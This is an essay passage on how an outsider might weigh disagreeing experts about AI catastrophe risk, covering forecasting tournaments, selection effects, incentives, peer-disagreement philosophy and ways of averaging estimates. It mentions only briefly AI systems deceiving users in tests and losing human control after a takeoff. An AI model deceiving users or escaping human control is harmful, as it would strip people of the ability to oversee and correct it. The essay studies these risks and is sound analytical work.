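The least flattering explanation is loyalty to one's group. For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If leading alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25 to 6 percent, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics looked to superforecasters instead. The superforecaster on the institute's forum suspected that the concerned have more at stake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. But superforecasters have a stake too, since their reputation rests on a way of thinking that treats dramatic change as unlikely.

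Rosenberg and colleagues think that trust explains the peer effect better than social pressure does. If the people whose judgement you respect most have all changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something important. The study supports this explanation in two ways. Participants appeared in the report under pseudonyms, so nobody had to defend a position in public, and the six concerned participants who changed their estimates all moved away from their own side's position. But if people trust only those who already agree with them, trust has a similar effect to loyalty, because the members of each group will wait for one another to change their minds first.

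The study can't separate unspoken reasons from loyalty, because people would follow their peers in either case. The institute has suggested that it might help to test whether the same people differ in how much they trust multi-step arguments in other debates, and whether that trust goes with more accurate forecasts. If the concerned also relied on long arguments about trade or medicine, their reasoning about AI would look like a general habit, and researchers could check its track record. If they did so only for AI, there would be much more reason to suspect special pleading.

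## Who counts as an expert on a risk that has never occurred?

In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned participants looked to alignment researchers and the sceptics looked to superforecasters, so they also disagreed about who the experts were. Nobody can settle this by checking who was right about earlier AI takeoffs, because there haven't been any.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert holds far more true beliefs about the main questions of a subject than most people do, and has the skill to answer new ones. In the weak sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and what the leading people in the field make of it. Two people who know the literature equally well and reach opposite conclusions can both be experts in the weak sense, but the one who is largely wrong isn't an expert in the strong sense. Many people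 are experts on AI risk in the weak sense, but a newcomer wants to know who is an expert in the strong sense, and nobody can check that yet.

### Goldman's evidence for novices

Goldman asks how someone who can't judge a subject could reasonably trust one expert over a rival. He lists five things she can look at: the arguments each side makes, how many other experts agree, the rivals' credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, but for AI they cover only smaller and nearer-term questions than whether a catastrophe will happen.

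A novice usually can't check an expert's arguments directly, because many of the premises are technical, but she can watch how experts debate. If one side answers every objection and the other has no reply to several, that is some evidence that the first side knows more, even if she can't tell whether its answers are right. By this test, the concerned did slightly better in the 2023 collaboration, because the sceptics left out the first argument when they summarised the other side's case. But Goldman warns against mistaking fluency for knowledge. Someone who works on AI risk full time has heard the common objections dozens of times and will answer them smoothly, whether or not the answers are good.

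Counting heads is harder than it looks. Suppose one expert is three times as likely to sound the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her warning multiplies a listener's odds by 3. If a second expert then agrees with her, the combined likelihood ratio is

3 × (chance he agrees with her if she is right) / (chance he agrees with her if she is wrong).

If he repeats her opinion 80 percent of the time whether she is right or wrong, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 and his agreement adds nothing. The same is true if he repeats it 40 percent of the time. If he examines her reasons and would agree 80 percent of the time when she is right but 60 percent when she is wrong, the total rises from 3 to 4. If he had studied the question separately and was as reliable as she is, it would rise to 9. The weight of his agreement depends on how likely he would have been to dissent if she had been wrong,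 so a few independent thinkers can outweigh many followers.

Within each side of the AI debate, people's views are not very independent. Safety researchers tend to read the same few books and forums, and superforecasters share a method and often discuss questions together. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are partial exceptions on the concerned side, since they made their names in machine learning and became worried late in their careers. Bengio has said he once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries.

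Credentials don't help an outsider much either. Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement, because it shows that established experts think the holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning certifies knowledge of machine learning, not of takeoff risk. A fellowship in AI safety shows that someone knows the ideas its organizers consider important, but not that those ideas are correct. Even the most prestigious credentials don't settle the question, since Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award and LeCun thinks the other two are wrong about the risk.

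### When experience produces good judgement

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when the intuitions of experienced people deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, while Klein had studied its successes among firefighters and others. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

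Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both. A stock trader who senses that a share is about to rise doesn't, because if public information predicted the rise, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein group long-term political forecasts with stock picking. They cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

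No group meets the conditions for expertise on AI catastrophe. One has never happened, so nobody has had the chance to learn which signs come before it, and most forecasters will get no feedback on a forecast for 2100 during their careers.

The feedback people do get may mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands. A sceptic about AI can make a milder version of this mistake by counting each year without a catastrophe as evidence for his view. If the danger comes from a takeoff, the years before it would pass without a catastrophe whether he was right or wrong. A safety researcher can likewise become too sure after seeing bad behaviour in a test designed to provoke it.

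Confidence is a poor guide as well. People tend to feel sure when their information fits together neatly, even if there isn't much of it. An outsider should therefore give little weight to how certain Eliezer Yudkowsky or Yann LeCun sounds.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, though, and many of the arguments about AI are explicit. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had never done it before, but they knew the physics and could test the engines beforehand. Someone could likewise be an expert on an unprecedented catastrophe if the separate parts of the reasoning had been tested. Some of the reasoning about AI can be tested. Researchers can run experiments on whether a model deceives its users, but not on whether a government would shut down a profitable system in time.

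### What each group knows

Professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. The groups that people consult about AI risk have the same problem:

| Group | What its members can learn from experience | What they mostly lack |
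|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Which methods make present systems work better | Practice in forecasting, and often knowledge of the arguments about risk |
| AI safety researchers | How present systems misbehave in tests | Proof that the tests say much about superhuman systems |
| Economists | How earlier technologies spread and affected growth and jobs | Cases in which a technology took over research itself |
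| Superforecasters | How often short-range predictions come true | Feedback on forecasts for distant decades, and usually technical training |

Economists are on this list because the risk depends partly on how much people will pay for protection, and economists have models of that. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes a model by Charles Jones in which inventors can work on either ordinary technology or safety. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while staying alive remains just as valuable, so society shifts its research towards safety. Rich countries seem to have done this, for example by devoting a growing share of research to health.

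If AI makes the world much richer, that is a reason for optimism only if people notice the danger and have time to respond, and in a fast takeoff they might not. In a related model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a larger economy can also be more dangerous.

An economist's view of AI risk can also depend on matters outside economics. One economist put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent, then told the interviewer Liron Shapira a couple of months later why he had raised his estimate. After seeing what AI agents could do, he thought it much more likely that AI would become extremely intelligent and autonomous before it had stable goals, which would make it like a genie. He may be right, but a machine-learning researcher is better placed to judge that.

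### Who chooses to study the risk

People who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, and this alone can make worry more common in the field than outside it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 computer-science students are worried about AI. If one in five of the worried students goes into AI safety and one in a hundred of the others does, the field gains 20 worried people and 9 unworried ones. About 69 percent of its new members are worried, compared with 10 percent of all the students, even though none of them has learned anything about the subject yet.

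By Hadshar's count, the 2022 persuasion tournament included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, and the experts were much more pessimistic. Clancy, a research fellow at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used their forecasts to ask whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did, so he had to decide whom to believe. He gave the superforecasters about a 3 in 4 chance of being right, partly because he saw signs of a "pessimism bias" among people with high estimates.

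Clancy grants that the experts may have known of dangers the superforecasters hadn't thought of, but he answers that the superforecasters had heard about them before making their final forecasts. This answer is less convincing for AI than for pandemics. The tournament apparently had few machine-learning specialists, so the superforecasters may not have heard the best technical arguments on either side.

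AI safety researchers aren't necessarily wrong just because worried people are more likely to enter the field. Most cancer specialists probably thought cancer was important before they studied it, and we still trust them because they can correct their mistakes by seeing how their patients fare. AI safety researchers can't check their largest claims this way. Some of them entered the field because the arguments persuaded them, and their presence is weak evidence that the arguments are good. Asking people what they thought before they heard the arguments would distinguish those who were persuaded from those who were already worried, but surveys rarely include this question.

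Selection affects low estimates too. Someone who finds the idea silly may never read about it, so his estimate is little evidence of how well the arguments stand up to scrutiny. And a researcher who studies AI risk for three years, decides it is small and moves on will no longer appear in a survey of safety researchers.

The arguments go through a similar selection. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, takes the danger seriously but is uneasy about estimates of the risk such as 80 percent by 2070, partly because selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on. If a hundred people spend their careers looking for ways AI could go wrong and two look for reasons it might not, a newcomer will meet far more arguments for alarm, even if equally many good arguments exist on each side. She can partly correct for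 this by judging the best few arguments on each side and ignoring how many there are.

### Are the unconcerned uninformed?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether experts who dismiss the danger know the arguments for taking it seriously. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements about AI. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

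Many respondents hardly knew the safety literature. Some 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and a third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem. The paper's abstract states that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

The people who knew least about the research were also the least worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

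Alternatively, worry may lead people to learn the vocabulary. Someone who worries about AI has more reason to look up "instrumental convergence" than someone who thinks AI is ordinary software. Knowing the terms would then be a sign of concern.

The survey results are consistent with either reading. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Even this weak correlation may come mostly from the safety researchers, who rejected the idea that the risks are overstated far more strongly than anyone else. They made up 9 percent of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. If they also scored two points higher than the others on the five-point scale for knowing the term, and scores typically varied by about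 1.3 points, the difference between this small group and everyone else would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among the other respondents.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field also had each participant read one short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then rate the statements again. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration studied the arguments for weeks and still weren't persuaded, so ignorance can't explain their scepticism.

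Unfamiliarity with the safety arguments may still explain why some people are unconcerned. A machine-learning researcher who says we can always turn the system off, and has never met the standard reply that a capable system might prevent this, hasn't thought much about that question. His opinion on it deserves little weight, though his opinion on whether present methods can lead to AGI may be excellent. The most concerned respondents, in turn, knew slightly less machine learning than the rest. Safety researchers were more inclined than academics or people in industry to think that existing methods can produce AGI, and their weaker technical knowledge could mislead them on that question.

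### Who gains from alarm, and who from reassurance?

Money can strongly affect what experts conclude. Goldman cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to pay for studies of their more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap. But a sensible doctor would still discount a company's praise for its own drugs and take seriously any criticism it made of them.

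In AI, experts' interests could bias their judgments of risk in different directions. People who call the warnings hype argue that saying AI could end the world makes it sound extremely powerful, which attracts investors. Strict rules could also hurt small competitors more than large ones. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells the technology, puts the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, according to International Business Times.

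People who study the risk for a living also need funders to believe in it. Goldman warns that a whole research community may habitually exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to win money. A novice would find this harder to notice than one person's bias, because everyone she could ask for a second opinion has the same habit. Clancy's preference for the superforecasters is slight evidence against such a habit, since he reached it while working for a foundation that funds AI risk research.

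Reassurance can be just as profitable. A developer that convinces legislators its systems are safe can release them sooner and avoid the cost of regulation, and its employees may benefit too if they own shares. Field's industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to think catastrophic risks are overstated, which is consistent with this incentive. But they also rejected more firmly the claim that safety work wastes time, which the incentive would not explain. The industry group was too small for either difference to mean much.

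Almost everyone has some stake in the answer, so a good way to test the hype explanation is to look at people who warn about AI even though they gain little or lose something by doing so.

### Testing the hype explanation

Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no AI product to sell, so his warnings are hard to explain as marketing. Although he has put a number on the risk, he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

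Jacob Coxon spent three years on the initial training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right about the executives, they are understating their worry in public, not hyping the risk.

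Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic. He added that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. This would be a strange advertisement for a company to choose, since regulators could respond by asking why the work continues.

Employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Slower development would normally lower the value of their shares, so this too looks like a statement against their interests. But it is weaker evidence than a resignation, because employees who sign a letter keep their salaries, and a company that is ahead might gain from a slowdown that also binds its rivals.

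These cases make it very unlikely that the warnings are mainly insincere. Hype may still explain why companies repeat some warnings so loudly and why journalists prefer the most frightening ones. A company can also benefit from its staff's sincere beliefs, since people who think they are building the most important technology in history may work harder and attract investors.

Sincere people can also lack the relevant expertise. Coxon knows a great deal about training models, but that gives him no special insight into whether governments would contain a dangerous one. Hubinger and Coxon worked at the same company, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between strangers would. Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Perhaps this is because senior staff see more of the evidence. But Anthropic's founders were already worried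 about AI when they started the company and probably hired people who felt the same, so its longest-serving employees may have been the most concerned from the beginning.

### Which experts should an outsider trust?

The political commentator Richard Hanania took up this question in a 2026 essay and recommended another by the economist Scott Sumner on judging p(doom) as an outsider. Sumner's essay includes a chart of expert estimates from 2022. They range from 0.1 to 100 percent and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many experts chose a number between 0.1 and 1 percent as between 1 and 10 percent, or between 10 and 100 percent. Answers to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey also vary widely, with a quarter of the researchers at or below 1 percent.

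Hanania's rule is that an outsider can usually trust experts when they agree, but on this subject, he writes, "the field can't agree on anything". (The essay carries an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company offering engineers at least $300,000 a year, though it is hard to see how that sponsor would gain from his conclusion.)

The rule is sound, but he applies it to the question on which people are least likely to agree. Estimating the overall risk requires judgements about computer science, economics, politics and war, and nobody is an expert on all of them. People agree more on narrower questions. In Field's survey, 77 percent of respondents, including most of the academics and people in industry, thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The statement is vague, and 43 percent of respondents thought the risks overstated, so at least a fifth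 must have held both views. But the result does show that few of them considered the subject a waste of time. The two sides of the 2023 collaboration likewise agreed that very capable AI will probably arrive this century.

An outsider can therefore apply Hanania's rule one question at a time, asking each group about what it knows. Machine-learning researchers are the best guides to whether present methods could produce AGI. Safety researchers know best how AI systems behave when someone tries to make them misbehave. Economists know more about how quickly companies would adopt such systems and what competition would push those companies to do. Superforecasters are good at noticing when a prediction is far more dramatic than what usually happens. None of these groups has much experience that would show whether people could regain control of a system more capable than themselves, which is one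 of the questions the concerned and the sceptics disagree about most.

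## How much should an outsider move when experts disagree?

An outsider has to respond to the disagreement itself, because she can't simply find the right group of experts and adopt its number. Suppose she thinks the risk is about 1 percent, then learns that some informed people say 0.1 percent and others say 20 percent. She could keep her estimate, move it towards one side, or take an average. Philosophers have studied this kind of problem closely, but mostly for disagreements between two equally competent people, and only part of their advice suits an outsider.

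### When rational people have to agree

Robert Aumann's proof that two rational people with the same priors must agree also requires their estimates to be common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) uses an example from Hal Finney to show how two people can reach agreement by learning from each other's estimates. Two coins land out of sight. Ann sees only the first, Ben sees only the second, and each estimates the probability that both are heads. Both coins are heads, so Ann and Ben each say 50 percent. When Ann hears Ben's answer, she knows that his coin is heads, because he would have said zero if it were tails. Ben learns the same about her coin, and both move to 100 percent. If they had averaged their first answers, they would have stayed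 at 50 percent.

In Aumann's theorem, ideal reasoners agree because each learns from the other's estimate, not because either compromises to keep the peace. In the debate about AI, people start from different priors, and *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that it is hard to make honest estimates common knowledge. A published risk estimate may be a considered judgement, a round number or an attempt to get attention. If a dispute lasts, at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false, but the theorem doesn't show an outsider which one, or who is at fault.

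### Splitting the difference

Two people are epistemic peers if they are equally good at judging a certain kind of question. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) discusses two friends who study the same statistics on whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s and reach opposite conclusions. Elga argues for the "equal weight view", on which each should think the other just as likely to be right.

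Elga's main argument, which seems right, is that giving your own judgment extra weight has an absurd consequence. Each time you and your friend disagreed, you would conclude that she had probably made the mistake. After a hundred disagreements, you would appear to have a better record than hers, even though nobody had checked any of the answers.

David Christensen, another defender of this kind of conciliation, relies on a principle he calls Independence, under which you have to set aside the disputed reasoning when you judge whether you or your opponent is more likely to be mistaken. Otherwise you could dismiss any opponent by pointing out that your argument proves her wrong.

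Elga admits that the view seems to have unpleasant consequences. Thoughtful people disagree about most interesting questions, so you would apparently have to give up nearly all your convictions about politics, philosophy and disputed science. And if you had 99 peers, your own careful study would count for a hundredth of your final opinion, so you might as well poll your peers instead of studying the question yourself. Elga thinks the view survives the first objection, but others have found both serious.

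Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the data on a chemical support a 5 percent chance that it is toxic, but two toxicologists misread them and say 60 and 80 percent. Both then move to 70 percent. If reason requires only that they split the difference, both are now reasonable, although neither has corrected the mistake. Under Kelly's alternative, the "Total Evidence View", both the original evidence and other people's opinions count, and someone who read the evidence correctly may be entitled to move less than someone who didn't.

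Kelly's point seems right as a description of what is rational, but it is hard to follow as advice, because someone who misread the data also thinks she read them correctly. It helps an outsider even less, because she can't interpret most of the technical evidence. She can still apply it on a smaller scale by checking the few parts of the argument she can follow and giving those some weight.

The equal weight view also runs into trouble when applied to itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everybody believes it, so its supporters should apparently become less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a fully conciliatory view gives incoherent advice in this case, and recommends giving ground on many subjects but not on how to handle disagreement. That exception looks a little ad hoc. But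 this is a problem for the general theory, and it gives an outsider no reason to ignore what experts say about AI.

### The case for modesty, and Yudkowsky's reply

Lewis defends an especially strong form of deference. He thinks your own conviction should count for no more than one other peer's, and that on most subjects you aren't even a peer. In his view, using your opinion to correct people who have spent years on a question is like using a sundial to correct an atomic clock. His practical rule is to find the right class of experts and believe what they agree on. If they don't agree, you should have little confidence in any answer.

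This rule still applies after a few months of reading. Lewis imagines someone who studies macroeconomics for that long and becomes a confident Keynesian. An observer who knows that professional economists remain divided would learn almost nothing from her taking a side, and she should give her own opinion as little weight as that observer would. Even if she shows that the experts are biased, she must also show that she is more reliable, and the same bias may affect her.

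Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in a book about when people can do better than the experts, mainly because he thinks it throws away information. In his view, someone who has learned probability theory, practised making forecasts and found that their forecasts improved should use all of that to estimate their own reliability, and not just the fact that they are one of the many people who think they reason well. A crank could claim the same advantages, but Yudkowsky doesn't think a rule for sensible people should be designed around what a crank might say.

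He also argues that modesty leads to absurd conclusions. Most agents who have believed themselves far more intelligent than any human were psychiatric patients, so a real superintelligence that judged itself only by that description would have to conclude that it was one too. He also asks why someone who must follow the majority doesn't believe in God. Lewis replies to this second point that most believers didn't reach their belief independently, so their numbers count for much less than they seem to. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10 percent.

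In practice the two men are closer than this suggests, because Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He once spent two months writing a teaching script against the advice of a colleague, Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise a lesson. The script failed. He had trusted his own judgement over hers even after hearing her reasons, so he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. Lewis grants that some contrarians do better than chance, but he thinks even the good ones are wrong more often than right. In his view, their dissent should lower your confidence in the consensus without making you adopt their position.

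Lewis's argument is stronger for someone new to AI. Yudkowsky allows people to trust their own judgment when they have evidence that it is good, and a newcomer has no such evidence on this subject. But "little confidence in any answer" is incomplete advice about a risk, because the newcomer still has to decide how likely the risk is.

A lack of evidence is not a good reason to put the chance of doom at 50 percent. A commenter on Zoellner's *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a forum post by a sceptic, starts from about 50 percent "for sheer lack of evidence either way". He argues that the cases for doom and for survival are equally incomplete, and that no species has ever built something cleverer than itself. But we know just as little about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, rule over us or leave for another planet. These can't each have a 50 percent chance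 of being what happens first, since the three would add up to 150 percent.

### Why an outsider is nobody's peer

A concerned alignment researcher and a sceptical superforecaster might reasonably treat each other as peers, but a newcomer is not a peer of either. If she applied the equal weight view anyway, her first impression would count for a third of her conclusion, which is too much.

She is closer to the bystander in one of Lewis's examples. Adam and Beatrice argue about whether a tree is an oak until each knows all of the other's reasons. Adam still thinks the probability is 80 percent, and Beatrice 40. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the two are equally good at identifying them. He should say 60 percent, because he has no reason to favour either person. Over thousands of such trees, he would do better by averaging their estimates than by leaning towards one person's.

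But Oliver, unlike a newcomer to AI, knows that there are only two parties, that they are equally reliable and that they have shared their evidence. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes how the philosopher Jonathan Matheson separates such idealised cases from everyday ones, in which it is unclear who is better placed, people share only some of their information, and the dispute may involve many parties over generations. Matheson accepts the equal weight view and its sceptical results in both kinds of case. Others may feel that most of the difficulty lies in moving from Oliver's case to real life.

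Elga divides the problem into deciding how far to trust an adviser and deciding what to do with the adviser's opinion given that level of trust. He leaves the first part aside because it is huge and different for every field, but outsiders to the AI debate will need to spend most of their effort on it.

His discussion of complete deference is useful here, though. Suppose you trust a weather forecaster's judgement entirely, and she gives a 5 percent chance of rain. She doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt her 5 percent. You should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding:

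P(H, given that her credences are P′) = P′(H, given X),

where H is the claim that it will rain and X is your extra information. An outsider can do the same with old risk estimates. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration hadn't seen the AI systems of 2026 or the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who trusts their judgement should therefore ask what they would say now, which could be higher or lower than what they said then.

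Complete deference to experts is rarely right. If a weather forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, you would decide that something was wrong with her. But a sceptical reader may dismiss every alarming estimate of AI risk the same way. If she listens only to experts whose estimates don't seem absurd to her, she isn't deferring to anyone.

Lewis's clock analogy also suggests that an outsider's own judgement is sometimes useful. A sundial can't improve on one atomic clock, but if two atomic clocks show three o'clock and nine o'clock, a glance at the sundial may reveal which is broken. When experts differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even a crude judgement could help if it can tell 0.12 percent from 20 percent. Most people's judgement about AI probably can't, because both sides' arguments sound plausible at first and nobody has practice in distinguishing such probabilities for events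 of this kind.

### Two averages of the same two numbers

The sceptics and the concerned in the 2023 collaboration ended with median estimates of 0.12 and 20 percent. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean of these is

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10.1%.

Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds against a catastrophe are about 832 to 1 for the sceptics and 4 to 1 for the concerned. Multiplying the two numbers and taking the square root gives

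√(832 × 4) ≈ 58,

so the combined odds are about 58 to 1 against, or 1.7 percent. An outsider who thinks she is merely averaging the experts has chosen between two answers that differ by a factor of six.

The arithmetic mean is the right rule if one group is right and you have no idea which. There is then a 50 percent chance that the risk is 20 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is 0.12 percent, which averages to 10.1 percent. The high estimate largely determines this result. If the sceptics said one in a million instead of 0.12 percent, the mean would fall only to about 10 percent, because it can't be lower than half the high estimate.

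The geometric mean makes more sense if you see both estimates as inaccurate readings of the same evidence, with errors that multiply the odds. One group's odds may be too high by some factor and the other's too low by a similar factor. The difference between 0.12 percent and one in a million is large on this scale, and replacing the first with the second would lower the combined estimate to 0.05 percent. A single overconfident sceptic can therefore distort the result a lot, and anyone who says exactly zero makes it zero.

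One advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether you combine the two groups' estimates before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't, and both groups update correctly. The geometric mean is about 15 percent either way, while the arithmetic mean is 53 percent if you average before the update and 36 percent if you average after it. Defenders of the arithmetic mean reply, reasonably, that the event should also increase your trust in the concerned group, who thought it more likely. If you adjust the weights accordingly, the 36 percent rises to 53 percent.

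The arithmetic mean does better when people split the catastrophe into types. Suppose the sceptics' 0.12 percent consists of 0.11 percent for misuse and 0.01 percent for AI acting on its own, while the concerned give 1 percent and 19 percent. Taking the arithmetic mean for each type and adding the results still gives 10.1 percent. Doing the same with the geometric mean gives about 0.8 percent, less than half of the 1.7 percent it gives for the totals, even though neither group's total has changed.

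You don't have to trust both sides equally, either. If you favour the sceptics 3 to 1, as Clancy favoured the superforecasters on pandemics, both averages fall:

| Rule | Equal trust | Three-quarters of the weight on the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.45% |

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, uses the geometric mean of the odds for risks that depend heavily on judgement. Six of its members estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the following ten. Their answers were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent, which the group combined into 9.7 percent; the arithmetic mean would have been 17.3 percent. One forecaster said their own estimate swung between 0.2 and 20 percent and suggested polling themselves and averaging the results, so the choice of rule can matter even when combining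 one person's estimates.

Both averages also assume that the experts are mostly looking at the same evidence. If two people each started at 1 percent and each reached 10 percent because of evidence the other had not seen, both averages would give 10 percent, but the correct answer would be 55 percent. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 11, so together they turn odds of 1 to 99 into 121 to 99. The AI experts rely largely on the same public papers and incidents, so 55 percent would be far too high for two of them who both said 10 percent.

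Each rule assumes something about the experts, so none is neutral. An outsider who has no view on whether one camp is right or both are somewhat wrong can only say that the combined figure under the two rules is somewhere between 2 and 10 percent. Reporting only one of the averages leaves out a good part of the uncertainty.

### A hundred experts with one argument

Averaging works well when people make independent mistakes. If a hundred people guess the number of sweets in a jar, some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Lewis notes that the error of the average is typically a tenth of one person's error. But if they all looked at the jar through the same distorting glass, they would share an error that averaging couldn't remove.

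When any two experts' errors have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake, a group of n experts is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For a hundred experts and a correlation of 0.1, this is about nine. For a correlation of 0.5 it is about two, and recruiting a thousand more experts would hardly help.

As an extreme case, suppose a hundred researchers became worried after reading the same book. Its central argument is attractive whether or not the danger is real, so it would convince 90 percent of such readers if the danger were real and 45 percent if it weren't. If the readers share whatever weakness makes the argument attractive, then learning that they are all convinced should perhaps double your odds that the danger is real, not double them once for each researcher. Even ten independent doublings would multiply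 the odds by 1,024.

Zoellner applies similar reasoning to the arguments themselves. He thinks most of the respectable ones are versions of the same idea, that AI will be powerful and powerful things can do unpredictable damage, so he counts them as one "bit" of evidence, which doubles the odds. He says this raises a forecasting market's 13 percent to 30, but doubling odds of 13 to 87 gives 26 to 87, or about 23 percent. He is right to count a repeated argument only once, but the arguments about AI aren't all repetitions. For example, the claim that developers can't control an AI system's goals could be false even if powerful things are often dangerous.

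Deference also makes opinions depend on one another. In another of Lewis's examples, Beatrice's and Charlie's own judgements are both 40 percent, but each defers halfway to Adam's 80 and announces 60. An observer who averages the three announcements gets 67 percent, although the average of their own judgements is 53, because Adam's judgement is in effect counted twice. In a comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a reader describes unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each mixing a personal observation with the average so far. The more they defer to that average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the right answer.

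Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two estimates, one based on how things look "by my lights" and one that takes everyone else's views into account, and usually to publish the first. Surveys of AI researchers generally ask for only one estimate, so nobody knows how much each answer reflects the respondent's own judgement and how much it reflects deference to prominent figures such as Geoffrey Hinton. Lewis also complained in 2017 that the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where many people worry about AI, deferred too much to a few "thought leaders". If that is still so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. Agreement among a hundred sceptics is also weaker evidence if they all rely on the same argument, that earlier predictions of doom failed.

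### Treating the dispute as evidence

An outsider can start from her own credence that the danger is real and update it by comparing how likely this kind of dispute would be if the danger were real with how likely it would be if it weren't. Averaging the experts' views would discard what she already believed. If the dispute is three times as likely when the danger is real, a starting credence of 1 percent rises to about 2.9 percent, because the odds go from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99. A starting credence of 0.1 percent rises to about 0.3 percent, and one of 10 percent rises to 25 percent.

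The factor of three is only an illustration, but people can argue about it sensibly if they spell out what else might have happened. In this invented example, the experts could have ended up in any of three situations:

| What the experts do | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Effect on the odds | A reader at 1% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all are alarmed | 20% | 1% | × 20 | 17% |
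| They stay deeply divided | 60% | 20% | × 3 | 2.9% |
| Nearly all are calm | 20% | 79% | × 0.25 | 0.26% |

A concerned person could defend a factor of three or more by arguing that specialists seldom warn that their own field may kill everyone. If the danger were imaginary, we might expect the best-informed people to lose interest after years of scrutiny, but some of the most distinguished have become more worried. If only 6 percent of harmless technologies would produce a dispute like this one, the factor is 10 and the reader's estimate rises to about 9 percent.

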